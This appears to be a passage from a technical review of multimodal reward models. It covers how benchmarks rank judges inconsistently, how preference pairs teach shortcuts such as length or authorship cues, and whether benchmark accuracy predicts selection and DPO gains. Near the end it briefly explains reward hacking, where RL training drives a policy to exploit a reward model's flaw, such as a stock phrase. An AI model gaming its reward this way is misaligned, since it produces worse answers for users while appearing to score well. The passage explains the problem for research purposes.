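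A model can also score high without training on the benchmark's named sources. In the same paper, a model trained on MMPR, a set of about two million pairs that isn't among those sources, got 95.5% of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs right, compared with 92.4% for one trained on RLAIF-V. Some of MMPR's material could still be related to the named sources, though. A cleaner test would leave out an entire source dataset during training and then report the score on the benchmark pairs taken from it.

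### Judges that change places between benchmarks

General models that nobody trained for judging also change places. *You Only Judge Once* tested three leading ones under its own procedure:

| Judge | VL-RewardBench, macro | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | MR²Bench-Image, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.0% | 64.6% | 71.8% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 82.4% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
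| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6% | 78.2% | 70.0% | 72.9% |

GPT-5 is first on three of the benchmarks and last on Multimodal RewardBench, almost 18 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench it leads Gemini by only two pairs and Claude by three, too few to rank the three models. The gap on Multimodal RewardBench is far too large to be sampling error. It might come from the test setup, since the later GPT-5.2 scored 75.3% in *DT2IT-MRM*, or from a category such as social bias, where one habit can decide hundreds of pairs. Scores by category would help tell which.

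The wider table has 11 general models, and their order on one benchmark does little to predict their order on another. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the judges in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.3 between VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, −0.3 between VL-RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench, and −0.1 between Multimodal RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench. With only 11 judges, these estimates are rough. Chance also affects the order on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, where all 11 scores lie within 14 points of each other and each has a standard error of about 3 to 3.6 points.

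An average over all the benchmarks hides these reversals. Across the six benchmarks in *You Only Judge Once*, GPT-5 averages 69.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67.7%. GPT-5 would therefore rank first, even though it trails both others by at least 13 points on the benchmark with by far the most image pairs.

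## What a reward model learns from chosen and rejected answers

Preference pairs label which answer is better but not why, so a reward model trained on them learns to give higher rewards to whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. That may be accuracy, but it may also be length, phrasing or patterns typical of the VLM that wrote the answers. This helps explain how a model trained on MM-RLHF could excel on MM-RLHF-RewardBench but do little better than guessing on VL-RewardBench.

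### Rewards have no fixed zero

Adding the same number to both rewards in a pair changes nothing, as noted earlier, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that the number can even be different for every prompt. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and f is any function of the prompt alone, then

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

predicts exactly the same preferences as r, since f(x) cancels out when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers to one prompt.

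Suppose a reward model gives the chosen and rejected restroom answers rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, and the chosen and rejected answers about a traffic light 0.9 and 0.1. A second model gives the restroom answers the same rewards but gives the traffic-light answers 5.9 and 5.1. The two fit the training pairs equally well, because the gap within each pair is 0.8 in both models. But the chosen restroom answer scores higher than both traffic-light answers in the first model and lower than both in the second.

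This does no harm when a developer uses the rewards to pick among answers to one prompt, or in RLHF, where Rafailov and colleagues show that both versions of the reward lead to the same best policy. It can cause problems when a developer compares rewards across prompts. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, found that low rewards from their model often indicated faulty training examples, such as empty answers or text that didn't match the image, and they suggest using the model to clean datasets. They also found that average rewards differed between types of task, so a single cutoff would remove more examples from some tasks than from others, even if the examples were equally good.

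### Every regular difference counts

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues work out which rewards would fit a set of pairs best if the model could give any answer any reward. Apart from a scale factor, the result is

ideal reward = ln(probability among the chosen answers / probability among the rejected answers) + a constant

An answer that is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones gets a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, plus the constant.

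This formula does not separate accuracy from other differences. Suppose 80% of the chosen answers in a dataset and 20% of the rejected ones contain a bulleted list, and lists have nothing to do with accuracy. The ideal reward adds ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, for a list and subtracts the same amount if there isn't one. The gap is 2.77, so the model predicts that an answer with a list beats one without it 94% of the time. That prediction is correct for these data. If the two answers in a pair are otherwise unrelated, only the chosen one has a list in 64% of pairs and only the rejected one in 4%, so the answer with the list wins in 64/68, or 94%, of the pairs where exactly one answer has a list.

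The formula assumes that the chosen and rejected answers in each comparison are drawn independently. This is only partly true of Li and colleagues' training, which processes eight pairs at a time and compares every chosen answer with all eight rejected ones. Seven of every eight comparisons are therefore between answers about different images. In the eighth, the rejected answer is an altered copy of the chosen one, so the formula doesn't hold. In a toy example with the same 80/20 split as above, including these comparisons lowers the ideal gap from 2.77 to 2.40.

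Comparing answers about different images also links the rewards for different prompts, so this method leaves only one constant free overall instead of one per prompt. But real reward models can't reach the ideal reward exactly, so the formula is best read as describing what training pushes a model towards.

### A red fence and a blue fence

If a model learns every regular difference between chosen and rejected answers, a builder who wants it to learn accuracy should make pairs that differ in little else. The edited captions that Li and colleagues use, described earlier, come close to this. For example, changing "red" to "blue" in a human-written caption about two brown horses beside a red fence keeps the author, length and style the same and alters one fact, which the model can check only by looking at the image.

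The original captions don't all have to be accurate. Suppose 90% of them are, and each edit turns an accurate caption into an inaccurate one or the reverse. The ideal reward gap between the accurate and inaccurate versions is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, in favor of the accurate one.

A simple program makes the edits without a model and can build 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. It swaps words that describe color, number, size or position, reorders sentences and drops some, or replaces the end of one caption with the end of another. In a small share of pairs, the rejected answer is the whole caption of a different image.

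Captions of other images are also free and certainly wrong for the image in question, but if every pair used one as the rejected answer, the model could reject them by topic alone. Suppose half of the captions for images like this one are about horses, compared with 1% of all captions. The ideal reward for a horse caption is then ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. The red-fence and blue-fence captions both get this reward. Captions of other images are accurate about their own images as often as the chosen captions are about theirs, so accuracy cancels out of the ratio.

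When Li and colleagues trained a 2B model only on such pairs, it reached 99% accuracy on the training task but 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. The untrained model, which picks the answer it assigns the higher probability, got 56.3%. Training on edited captions gave 58.2%. The social bias pairs probably account for all of the 2.3-point gap between the two trained models. The model trained on other images' captions got 22.4% of those pairs right, and the one trained on edited captions got 45.1%. If these pairs make up 11% of the test, as in the released benchmark, that difference contributes about 2.5 points to the overall gap.

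High accuracy on training-style pairs is also weak evidence of a good reward when the pairs use edited captions. With one edit per caption, a small reward layer on the frozen 2B model got 82% of held-out pairs of this kind right. With an average of 13.6 edits, it got 99.6% right, but its score on Multimodal RewardBench rose by less than one point.

### Learning who wrote the answer

Another way to make pairs is to label a person's caption as chosen and a VLM's caption of the same image as rejected. Li and colleagues trained a model on such pairs, and it scored only 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench. They conclude that it had learned to tell human writing from a model's. VLMs wrote most of the benchmark's answers, and in those pairs the more human-sounding answer was evidently more often the rejected one. Reversing every verdict would have given 64.0%, well above the untrained model's score,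 so recognizing typical VLM writing may be a useful shortcut on this benchmark.

In a related test, a reward model was trained on pairs where the chosen answer was a VLM's own caption and the rejected answer was an edited copy of it. It scored 68.9%, about the same as a model trained on edited human captions. The source of the chosen answer mattered little as long as the rejected answer came from the same source.

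Several public reward models may also have learned to recognize who wrote an answer. For part of their training data, Zang and colleagues took the chosen answers from existing training sets and had a single VLM write all the rejected ones. To control for length, they removed pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer. The finished model was still sensitive to style. On RM-Bench, a text benchmark that tests for this, its accuracy fell from 87.5% on the easy pairs to 47.4% on the hard pairs. They acknowledge that the model has style biases, but these results can't show which part of the training data caused them.

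In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a similar cue while cleaning data. They trained a preliminary reward model and used it to find pairs in which the chosen answer's reward was low or only slightly higher than the rejected answer's. GPT-4o then wrote a new chosen answer for each pair. This probably improved many chosen answers, but it also made GPT-4o's style more common among them. If GPT-4o had written 30% of the chosen answers and 5% of the rejected ones, its style alone would add ln 6, or about 1.8, to the ideal reward. The paper doesn't report the real shares.

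### Teaching a model to ignore a cue

A pair of equally long answers doesn't reward length, but it also doesn't teach the model that length is irrelevant, so any length preference the model gets from elsewhere remains. Word swaps left caption length unchanged, yet of the 2B and 8B models trained by Li and colleagues, one came to prefer longer answers and the other shorter ones, as described earlier. One likely source of these preferences is the comparisons between captions of different images, which vary in length. Another is that some of the other edits shorten a caption. Across all the pairs, the rejected caption is about 5% shorter on average.

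To learn that a cue is irrelevant, a reward model needs pairs in which the cue varies but quality doesn't, and tied pairs can provide this. For example, if people consider two captions equally good but one is twice as long, training on the tie pushes their rewards closer together. Wang and colleagues excluded ties from their data as ambiguous. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) instead trains on ties, selecting those expected to most reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant cues.

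A developer can also add pairs that deliberately vary a cue. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for text models with pairs of answers that differed in features such as length, structure or jargon. The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. They disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Further training on such pairs reduced disagreement with people by an average of 6.9%, a fairly small gain for data aimed directly at the problem.

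### Two reward heads with the same score

Even when every pair is made by editing a caption, the choice of pairs can change what the reward model learns. Li and colleagues show this with two reward heads, the small trained layers that turn the frozen VLM's internal state into a reward.

For such a head, they derive how the pairs determine its weights. The VLM represents each answer as a list of numbers, and subtracting the rejected answer's list from the chosen one's gives the difference for that pair. The head's weights follow the average of these differences, with each pair counted in proportion to the probability that the head still gives it the wrong order. A pair that the head orders correctly with 95% confidence counts a tenth as much as one on which it is undecided. The derivation assumes a simpler training procedure than the one they used, but it explains why changing the mix of pairs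 can change the direction of the head's weights.

The pairs for each head were chosen with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. One head was trained on the quarter of the pairs in which the edit lowered the match most, and the other on the quarter in which it lowered the match least.

| Test | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, without VQA and social bias | 59.7% | 60.3% |
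| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The second head is apparently the one trained on edits that CLIP could detect. In a repeat with a 4B model, the head trained on those edits also did better on hallucination, scoring 76.5% against 72.1%.

The heads are less than one point apart on Multimodal RewardBench, a difference of about 18 pairs out of 3,003. On hallucination they are 6.4 points apart, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, assuming the two scores are independent. The gap in reasoning is about as large, but it comes from only 317 pairs and is less than twice its standard error. So the evidence that the heads differ is fairly strong for hallucination and weaker for reasoning.

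Two different rewards can get the same score because a benchmark records only which answer in each pair has the higher reward. Suppose one head gives two points for each correct fact and one point for orderly reasoning, and another head reverses these weights. They agree on every pair in which the chosen answer is better in both respects. They can disagree when the chosen answer has more correct facts but less orderly reasoning, yet their total scores can still be similar if each head ranks about half of these pairs correctly. In this experiment, the category scores were enough to reveal the difference.

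It is less clear what made the two sets of pairs different. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words) of a text, and the captions averaged 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the edit came after this cutoff, and the pairs with the smallest drops came from this group. These edits may have been just as easy to see in the image as the others. The experiment shows that different pairs can produce different rewards with the same total score, but not that visually obvious edits improve hallucination judging.

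Changes to the training procedure mattered much less than these choices. Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings, and all reached at least 99.5% on training-style pairs. Choosing among them changed the benchmark score by only 0.03 points.

### Text-only shortcuts

Edited captions force a model to use the image, at least for simple one-word swaps, but most public preference pairs don't. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues tested how much reward models trained on such pairs depend on text alone. They trained separate reward models on three datasets described earlier (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V), all starting from the same 8B VLM, and removed the images from training, testing or both.

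| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Each model in this table was tested on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. Prompted judges also lose little accuracy without the image, as described earlier, but the trained models had learned text patterns specific to each dataset.

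Those patterns often failed on the other datasets. The next table shows the models trained and tested with images.

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy was 91.4% on the familiar datasets and 68.1% on the new ones. The model trained on POVID got every POVID pair right but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since a model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback prompts averaged 78.8% on the two new datasets, almost the same as the 79.3% from training on all 79,000.

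Length probably explains some of the failure. The chosen answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs but in 67.8% of RLHF-V's. If few pairs are tied on length, always picking the shorter answer would be right on about 68% of POVID's pairs and 32% of RLHF-V's. But the text-only models stayed nearly as accurate on test pairs balanced for length, so they must have used other cues too. One was that POVID's added errors often include descriptions the question didn't ask for. A model can learn to score answers with such descriptions lower without checking whether the descriptions are true.

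Li and colleagues also measured what happens when the text clues fail. They used each text-only model to divide the pairs from a new dataset into those it got right and those it got wrong. The matching model with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. This suggests that it relied on similar clues, but the figure probably overstates the problem. Mislabeled pairs and pairs that are hard for any model tend to end up in the group the text-only model got wrong, so even two models that used images well would show some gap.

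### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Their remedy is to train two copies of the reward model side by side, one with images and one without. The text-only copy shows which pairs are easy to settle from the text, and the training of the other copy gives those pairs less weight. The weight of a pair is

weight = L_text / (L_text + L_image)

where L is each copy's loss on the pair, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label. Suppose the copy with images gives the chosen answer a 70% chance of winning, a loss of 0.36. If the text-only copy gives it 95%, its loss is 0.05 and the pair's weight is about 0.13. If the text-only copy gives it 20%, its loss is 1.61 and the weight is 0.82, more than six times as much.

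A method that favors pairs a model gets wrong could also favor mislabeled pairs, as difficulty filtering does. The formula gives some protection against this because the weight approaches 1 only when the copy with images does much better than the one without. If both copies score the rejected answer higher and have equal losses, the weight is 0.5.

With this method, average accuracy on new datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have rejected the method because of that drop. Smaller models, with 2B and 4B parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on new datasets. The text-only copy is used only during training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

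Developers can also make pairs whose text contains no clue to the label. *DT2IT-MRM* does this with 133,000 pairs built from datasets in which people compared two generated images. Each prompt shows both images in random order. One answer says the first image is better and the other says the second is better, so a model without the images could only guess. Adding these pairs to 337,000 others raised accuracy by 1.4 points on VL-RewardBench, 0.5 on Multimodal RewardBench and 3.5 on MM-RLHF-RewardBench.

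### Wrong labels

Even correctly labeled pairs can contain misleading clues, and many public pairs also have wrong labels. Random labeling errors shrink the reward gap between better and worse answers but don't reverse it. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the ideal gap between a clearly better answer and a worse one is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so the better answer still has the higher reward. Systematic errors are more harmful. If a labeling model regularly chooses confident wrong answers on geometry problems, the reward model will learn to give those answers higher rewards.

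*DT2IT-MRM* shows how much uncleaned data can harm a reward model. The researchers trained one model on their own pairs, a second on those pairs plus five uncleaned public datasets, and a third on the same combination after cleaning the public datasets.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own pairs only | 470,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
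| Plus uncleaned public pairs | 942,000 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| Plus cleaned public pairs | 929,000 | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Doubling the data with uncleaned pairs lowered accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench by 5.1 points. It raised accuracy on MM-RLHF-RewardBench by 8.2 points, almost certainly because MM-RLHF was one of the added datasets. The researchers attribute the losses to noise in the public labels. But the uncleaned pairs also contain the text shortcuts described above, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

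The cleaning removed only about 13,000 pairs, or 1.4% of the total, so most of its effect must have come from changing labels. Several existing reward models first scored each pair. The researchers took the pairs on which these models favored the rejected answer and flipped the labels of the half with the strongest disagreement. Their own reward model then checked every pair, and a group of VLMs voted on those where it disagreed with the label. The researchers retrained the reward model on the corrected data and repeated the process.

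Cleaning labels with existing reward models is much cheaper than having a commercial VLM relabel everything, but it is partly circular and corrects only mistakes that the models don't share. If the existing models all score longer answers higher, they could flip a correct label when the better answer is short, and a new model with the same bias would agree with the flipped label.

### Building cleaner pairs

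*DT2IT-MRM* tries to prevent these problems for its own image questions by using the same-model answers, reference answers and two scoring passes described earlier. GPT-5.2 rates each answer from 0 to 10 on six qualities, including accuracy, completeness and language, and weights the qualities to suit the question.

If all the answers are good, the researchers add noise to the image and have the same VLM answer again, which produces worse answers. As with the red-fence edit, the source stays the same while the answer becomes less accurate, but here the model makes the mistakes itself. The text may still contain a clue to which answer is worse, for example if the VLM hedges more when it can't see the image clearly.

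The second scoring pass, in which GPT-5.2 sees each answer alone, guards against position bias in the first.

| Method | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the answers together | 355,000 | 74.7% | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| Plus added better or worse answers | 405,000 | 75.6% | 77.2% | 79.4% |
| Plus scoring each answer alone | 337,000 | 77.7% | 78.8% | 81.2% |

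The two passes disagreed on 68,000 pairs, about 17% of the set, and accuracy rose on all three benchmarks when these were dropped. The smaller set, with its more reliable labels, was evidently more useful than the larger one. Part of the gain may come from dropping pairs whose answers are nearly equal, since their scores are the most likely to switch order between passes.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of taking both answers from the same model. The models trained on this data had higher overall accuracy than those trained on equal numbers of public pairs, but the public pairs also differ in their prompts, labels and answer quality. The captions by people and VLMs in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* are stronger evidence that mixing authors can do harm, although in those pairs one kind of author always wrote the chosen caption and the other always wrote the rejected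 one. A direct test would keep the prompts and scoring the same and change only whether the two answers come from one model or two.

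## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness

Developers choose a judge by its benchmark score because they expect a more accurate judge to select better answers or train a better policy. Researchers have tested this by giving several judges the same task and comparing the results with the judges' benchmark scores. The more accurate judges do better when the judges differ widely in ability and only select among finished answers. The results are mixed when the judges are close in ability or when their choices serve as training data.

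### Selecting one answer out of eight

For VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues ran the test on MMMU-Pro, the college-exam questions described earlier. Two small VLMs, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, each wrote eight answers per question. Six generative judges then each selected one of the eight by comparing them in pairs. GPT-4o's selections raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across the six judges, the Pearson correlation between a judge's VL-RewardBench accuracy and the improvement from its selections was 0.946 for Qwen2-VL's answers and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision's, on a scale where 0 is no linear relationship and 1 is a perfect rising line.

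Hu and colleagues did the same for Multimodal RewardBench 2, with seven judges and four outside benchmarks, one for each of its tasks. A stronger and a weaker model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and each judge picked a winner by knockout tournament. All eight correlations were above 0.8. On EMMA, the outside benchmark for reasoning, GPT-5's selections raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32% to 45%. Hu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges because researchers often use them to grade answers.

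### How much six or seven judges can show

With so few judges, these correlations are imprecise. The usual way to put a range around a correlation r from n judges is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3)

Using Fisher's z-transformation, a correlation of 0.914 across six judges has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.99. The interval is 0.58 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.946, also with six judges, and 0.12 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.8 with seven. Benchmark accuracy and success at selection are therefore very probably related, but the correlation could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect. Repeating the test with a second policy adds less evidence than it seems to, because the judges are the same.

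The judges also differ a lot in general ability. The 16 models in the main VL-RewardBench test had overall accuracies from 28% to 67%, and a model that is better at nearly everything will usually win on both measures. A developer is more often choosing between judges that are close together. If the relationship stays linear with the same amount of scatter, but the spread of scores shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, the correlation becomes

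r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

A correlation of r = 0.914 would fall to about 0.49 if the models' scores had a quarter of the spread. The same benchmark would then be a much weaker guide to usefulness.

MMMU-Pro also supplied many of the prompts for VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs, so the test is weak evidence about selection on other kinds of request. A judge that can solve an exam question can pick the correct answer from eight without special skill at judging. Each judge's own accuracy on MMMU-Pro might have predicted the improvement just as well, and reporting it would show whether the benchmark has any additional predictive value. Hu and colleagues' test avoids the overlap in prompts, since EMMA isn't among the sources of their reasoning pairs.

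### Judges that are close together

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues compared judges that were much more alike, including the 2B and 8B reward models they had trained on edited captions. Two policies, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts, which were caption requests or questions about images. The researchers concluded that a reward model's higher benchmark accuracy predicted neither a larger nor a smaller improvement in selection.

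The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers on 500 hard questions that a Claude model wrote. Majority vote picks the most common final answer. The untrained judge picks the answer that a 2B VLM assigns the highest probability.

| Selection method | Answers from the 2B policy | Answers from the 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Untrained 2B judge | 71.4% | 76.0% |
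| 2B reward model | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| 8B reward model | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Correct answer whenever there is one | 94.0% | 88.4% |

The 8B reward model was the better selector for the 2B policy, while the 2B reward model was better for the 8B policy. Li and colleagues describe the second result as the reverse of the benchmark order. The 8B reward model does rank higher on VL-RewardBench, by 68.2% to 66.9%, and on Multimodal RewardBench when the VQA and social bias pairs are excluded. But the 2B reward model leads on the full Multimodal RewardBench because of the social bias pairs discussed earlier, so a developer using that total would have predicted the second result correctly.

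The reliability of the policy's majority answer, which no preference benchmark measures, mattered more than the choice between the two reward models. The 8B policy often repeated the same wrong answer, so the majority was wrong on about a third of the questions, and every outside judge beat majority voting by 7 to 11 points. On MathVista and MMMU, where agreement among the answers was a good sign that they were right, majority voting beat the reward models by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

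These reward models all share one design, and their scores differ only modestly. Their results are good evidence that a small lead on a benchmark is a poor guide to selection, but they don't contradict the larger gains from much stronger judges.

### A reward model trained on the policy's own errors

The same paper has a stronger example, in which the better selector had the lower benchmark score. The example relies on CHAIR, a measure of hallucination in captions that checks the objects a caption mentions against human labels in COCO, a collection of photographs. CHAIRs is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, and CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that are wrong. If a photo shows a dog and a ball but the caption mentions a dog, a ball and a kite, the caption counts as hallucinated in CHAIRs and contributes one wrong mention out of three to CHAIRi. Neither version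 counts wrong colors or invented actions.

Li and colleagues had each reward model select one of 16 captions for each of 1,000 COCO photographs, in two sets of 500. Averaged over the two sets and the two policies that wrote the captions, the 8B reward model's selections had a CHAIRs, the share of captions that mention an object not in the photograph, of 39.7%. Random selection gave 39.1%, and having each policy write one caption by always taking its most probable next word gave 37.1%. A perfect selector would have reached about 8% with the same 16 captions per photograph.

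The reward models couldn't tell which caption in a pool of 16 had the fewest errors. Even one that gets 76.5% of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs right did no better than chance. When Li and colleagues inserted one error into copies of the captions, every judge they tested ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. But the gap in reward was only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of the rewards within a pool, so other differences between separately written captions could easily outweigh it.

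The researchers then trained a new 2B reward model on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own answers, one right and one wrong. They used CHAIR to judge the captions and answer keys to judge the answers to questions. The captions the new model selected scored 5.1 points lower on CHAIRs than the policies' single captions, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 7.1 points. Yet the model scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, against 66.9% and 68.2% for the 2B and 8B models trained on edited captions. It did worse even on the hallucination pairs, scoring 68.8% against 76.9% for the model it replaced.

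The training labels and the final measurement both came from CHAIR, so the result shows that the captions mention fewer absent COCO objects, not necessarily that they are more accurate. A reward model that learned to favor captions naming fewer objects could also lower CHAIRs. A separate measure of hallucination and a check that the captions stayed informative would help determine whether accuracy improved.

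The 5.1 points probably also overstate the gain on new images, because the training pairs came from the same pools of answers that the model later selected from. When Li and colleagues left one of the two caption sets out of training, the gain on that set was 4.1 points, compared with 6.3 when they included it. The 95% interval for the smaller gain is 1.1 to 6.9 points, which still excludes zero.

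But better selection doesn't have to come with a lower benchmark score. About 70% of the new pairs were about correct answers to questions, so the training covered much less of what VL-RewardBench tests. The new model scored 53.9% on the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, slightly above its predecessor's 53.3%. A 4B model trained first on edited captions and then on the policy's errors reached 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, one point higher than with edited captions alone.

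### Choosing pairs for DPO

A judge can also pick the chosen and rejected answers for DPO training. *DT2IT-MRM* tests three scalar reward models at both selecting answers and building training data. For selection, each reward model picked the best of four answers from each of three VLMs on three sets of open-ended requests, which makes nine comparisons. For training, each built the preference pairs for a DPO run on LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The Best-of-4 row shows the mean gain over the nine comparisons, calculated for this report.

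| Measure | IXC-2.5-Reward | Skywork-VL Reward | DT2IT-MRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 65.8% | 73.1% | 83.5% |
| VL-RewardBench, macro | 70.0% | 69.0% | 77.0% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 66.6% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 71.2% | 65.9% | 89.4% |
| Best-of-4, mean gain in points | 1.3 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild after DPO (78.7 before) | 82.5 | 80.6 | 84.6 |
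| LLaVA-Wilder after DPO (60.9 before) | 64.4 | 63.1 | 73.3 |
| MMHal-Bench after DPO (2.93 before) | 3.11 | 3.04 | 3.18 |

Skywork-VL Reward has higher overall accuracy than IXC-2.5-Reward on the two large benchmarks, and it selected better answers in eight of the nine comparisons. But the policy trained on IXC's pairs did better than the one trained on Skywork's on all three tests. The ranking reverses even when the policy and test are the same. On LLaVA-Wilder, a set of varied user requests, Skywork's selections from LLaVA-OneVision's answers scored 73.1 and IXC's scored 64.5, but the policy trained on Skywork's pairs scored 63.1 and the one trained on IXC's scored 64.4.

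Whether the benchmarks predicted the training result depends on which score a developer uses. IXC leads on VL-RewardBench's macro accuracy and on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. *Learning What Matters* by Chen and colleagues reports nearly equal macro scores in its own comparison, 68.8% for Skywork and 68.6% for IXC. Yu and colleagues found IXC nine points ahead on MLLM-as-a-Judge. IXC gets 84.7% of VL-RewardBench's general pairs right, compared with 66.0% for Skywork, and the training tests consist largely of general requests. IXC's advantage on general pairs could explain why its pairs trained a better policy, but not why it was the worse selector on the same kind of request.

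One possible reason is that DPO needs a rejected answer as well as a chosen one. A reward model could be good at finding the best of several answers and still pick rejected answers that differ from the best one mainly in style. The reversal may also be noise, since the gaps after DPO are only 1.9, 1.3 and 0.07 points and there is one result per reward model. DT2IT-MRM scored highest of the three reward models on every benchmark in the table and was also best in every selection and training test, but the benchmarks gave conflicting results for the other two.

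A language model usually grades the answers on open-ended tests such as LLaVA-in-the-Wild. If the grader and the reward model both rate detailed answers higher, a policy can raise its score by adding detail that its users don't want.

### Randomly picked pairs

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues also trained the 2B policy with DPO on its own answers, picking pairs in three ways. Checked pairs matched a right answer with a wrong one. Reward-model pairs matched the answer the 8B model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. Random pairs were two answers in arbitrary order, so their labels carried no information.

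| Training pairs | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 |
| Checked | 41.4% | 7.3% | 242 |
| Reward model | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 |
| Random | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 |

Random pairs did as well as checked pairs on CHAIRs, about two points behind the reward model's pairs. On CHAIRi, random pairs made almost no difference, and checked pairs helped most. The reward model's pairs also made captions 7% shorter, which leaves fewer chances to mention an absent object. None of the pairs changed accuracy on MathVista or MMMU by more than 1.8 points.

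Li and colleagues conclude that the labels added little over random pairs, but the training may have been too weak to show the labels' effect. At the start of DPO, the policy and its reference copy are identical, so the formula gives every chosen answer a 50% chance of being preferred and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. After training, the loss was still between 0.64 and 0.68. Random labels give DPO nothing consistent to learn, and the drop from 44.6% to 41.2% is 17 captions out of 500, which could well be chance.

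With stronger training, the choice of pairs can matter a lot. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B write 32 answers to each training question on diagrams, charts and multi-step reasoning, then built DPO pairs from them in two ways. Pairs based on the final outcome lowered the policy's average score on the matching tests from 81.1 to 75.8, while the checklist method described earlier raised it to 82.7.

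A judge that always agreed with the answer key would reproduce outcome-based labels and score perfectly on benchmark pairs labeled that way, but training a policy on its pairs could still make the policy worse. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the checklist method also dropped answers with repetition loops, required a clear gap between the two answers and let each answer appear in at most two pairs. On a separate test, removing only the reuse limit lowered the trained policy's score from 61.0 to 59.3.

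### Stronger optimization

Best-of-N selection limits how much damage a flawed judge can do. The judge can only pick from answers the policy has already written, so choosing one of eight makes any particular answer at most eight times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, because training keeps moving the policy towards whatever earns a high reward. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a particular flaw.

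A reward model's flaw can have a large effect in training while barely changing its benchmark score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a stock phrase, and the reward model wrongly rates answers with that phrase above all others. About 0.2% of benchmark pairs would include such an answer, so the flaw would lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-8 selection would pick an answer with the phrase on about 0.8% of prompts. Reinforcement learning could teach the policy to use the phrase every time, unless the penalty for moving away from the starting policy kept it from doing so.

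Zou, Hong and colleagues (*Beyond Reward Scoring*, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL policies on the same 39,369 preference pairs about helpfulness and safety, using several methods. These included PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, and GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. One of the tests, SIUO, covers requests where the danger comes from the combination of image and text. It measures how many answers are safe, how many are effective and how many are both.

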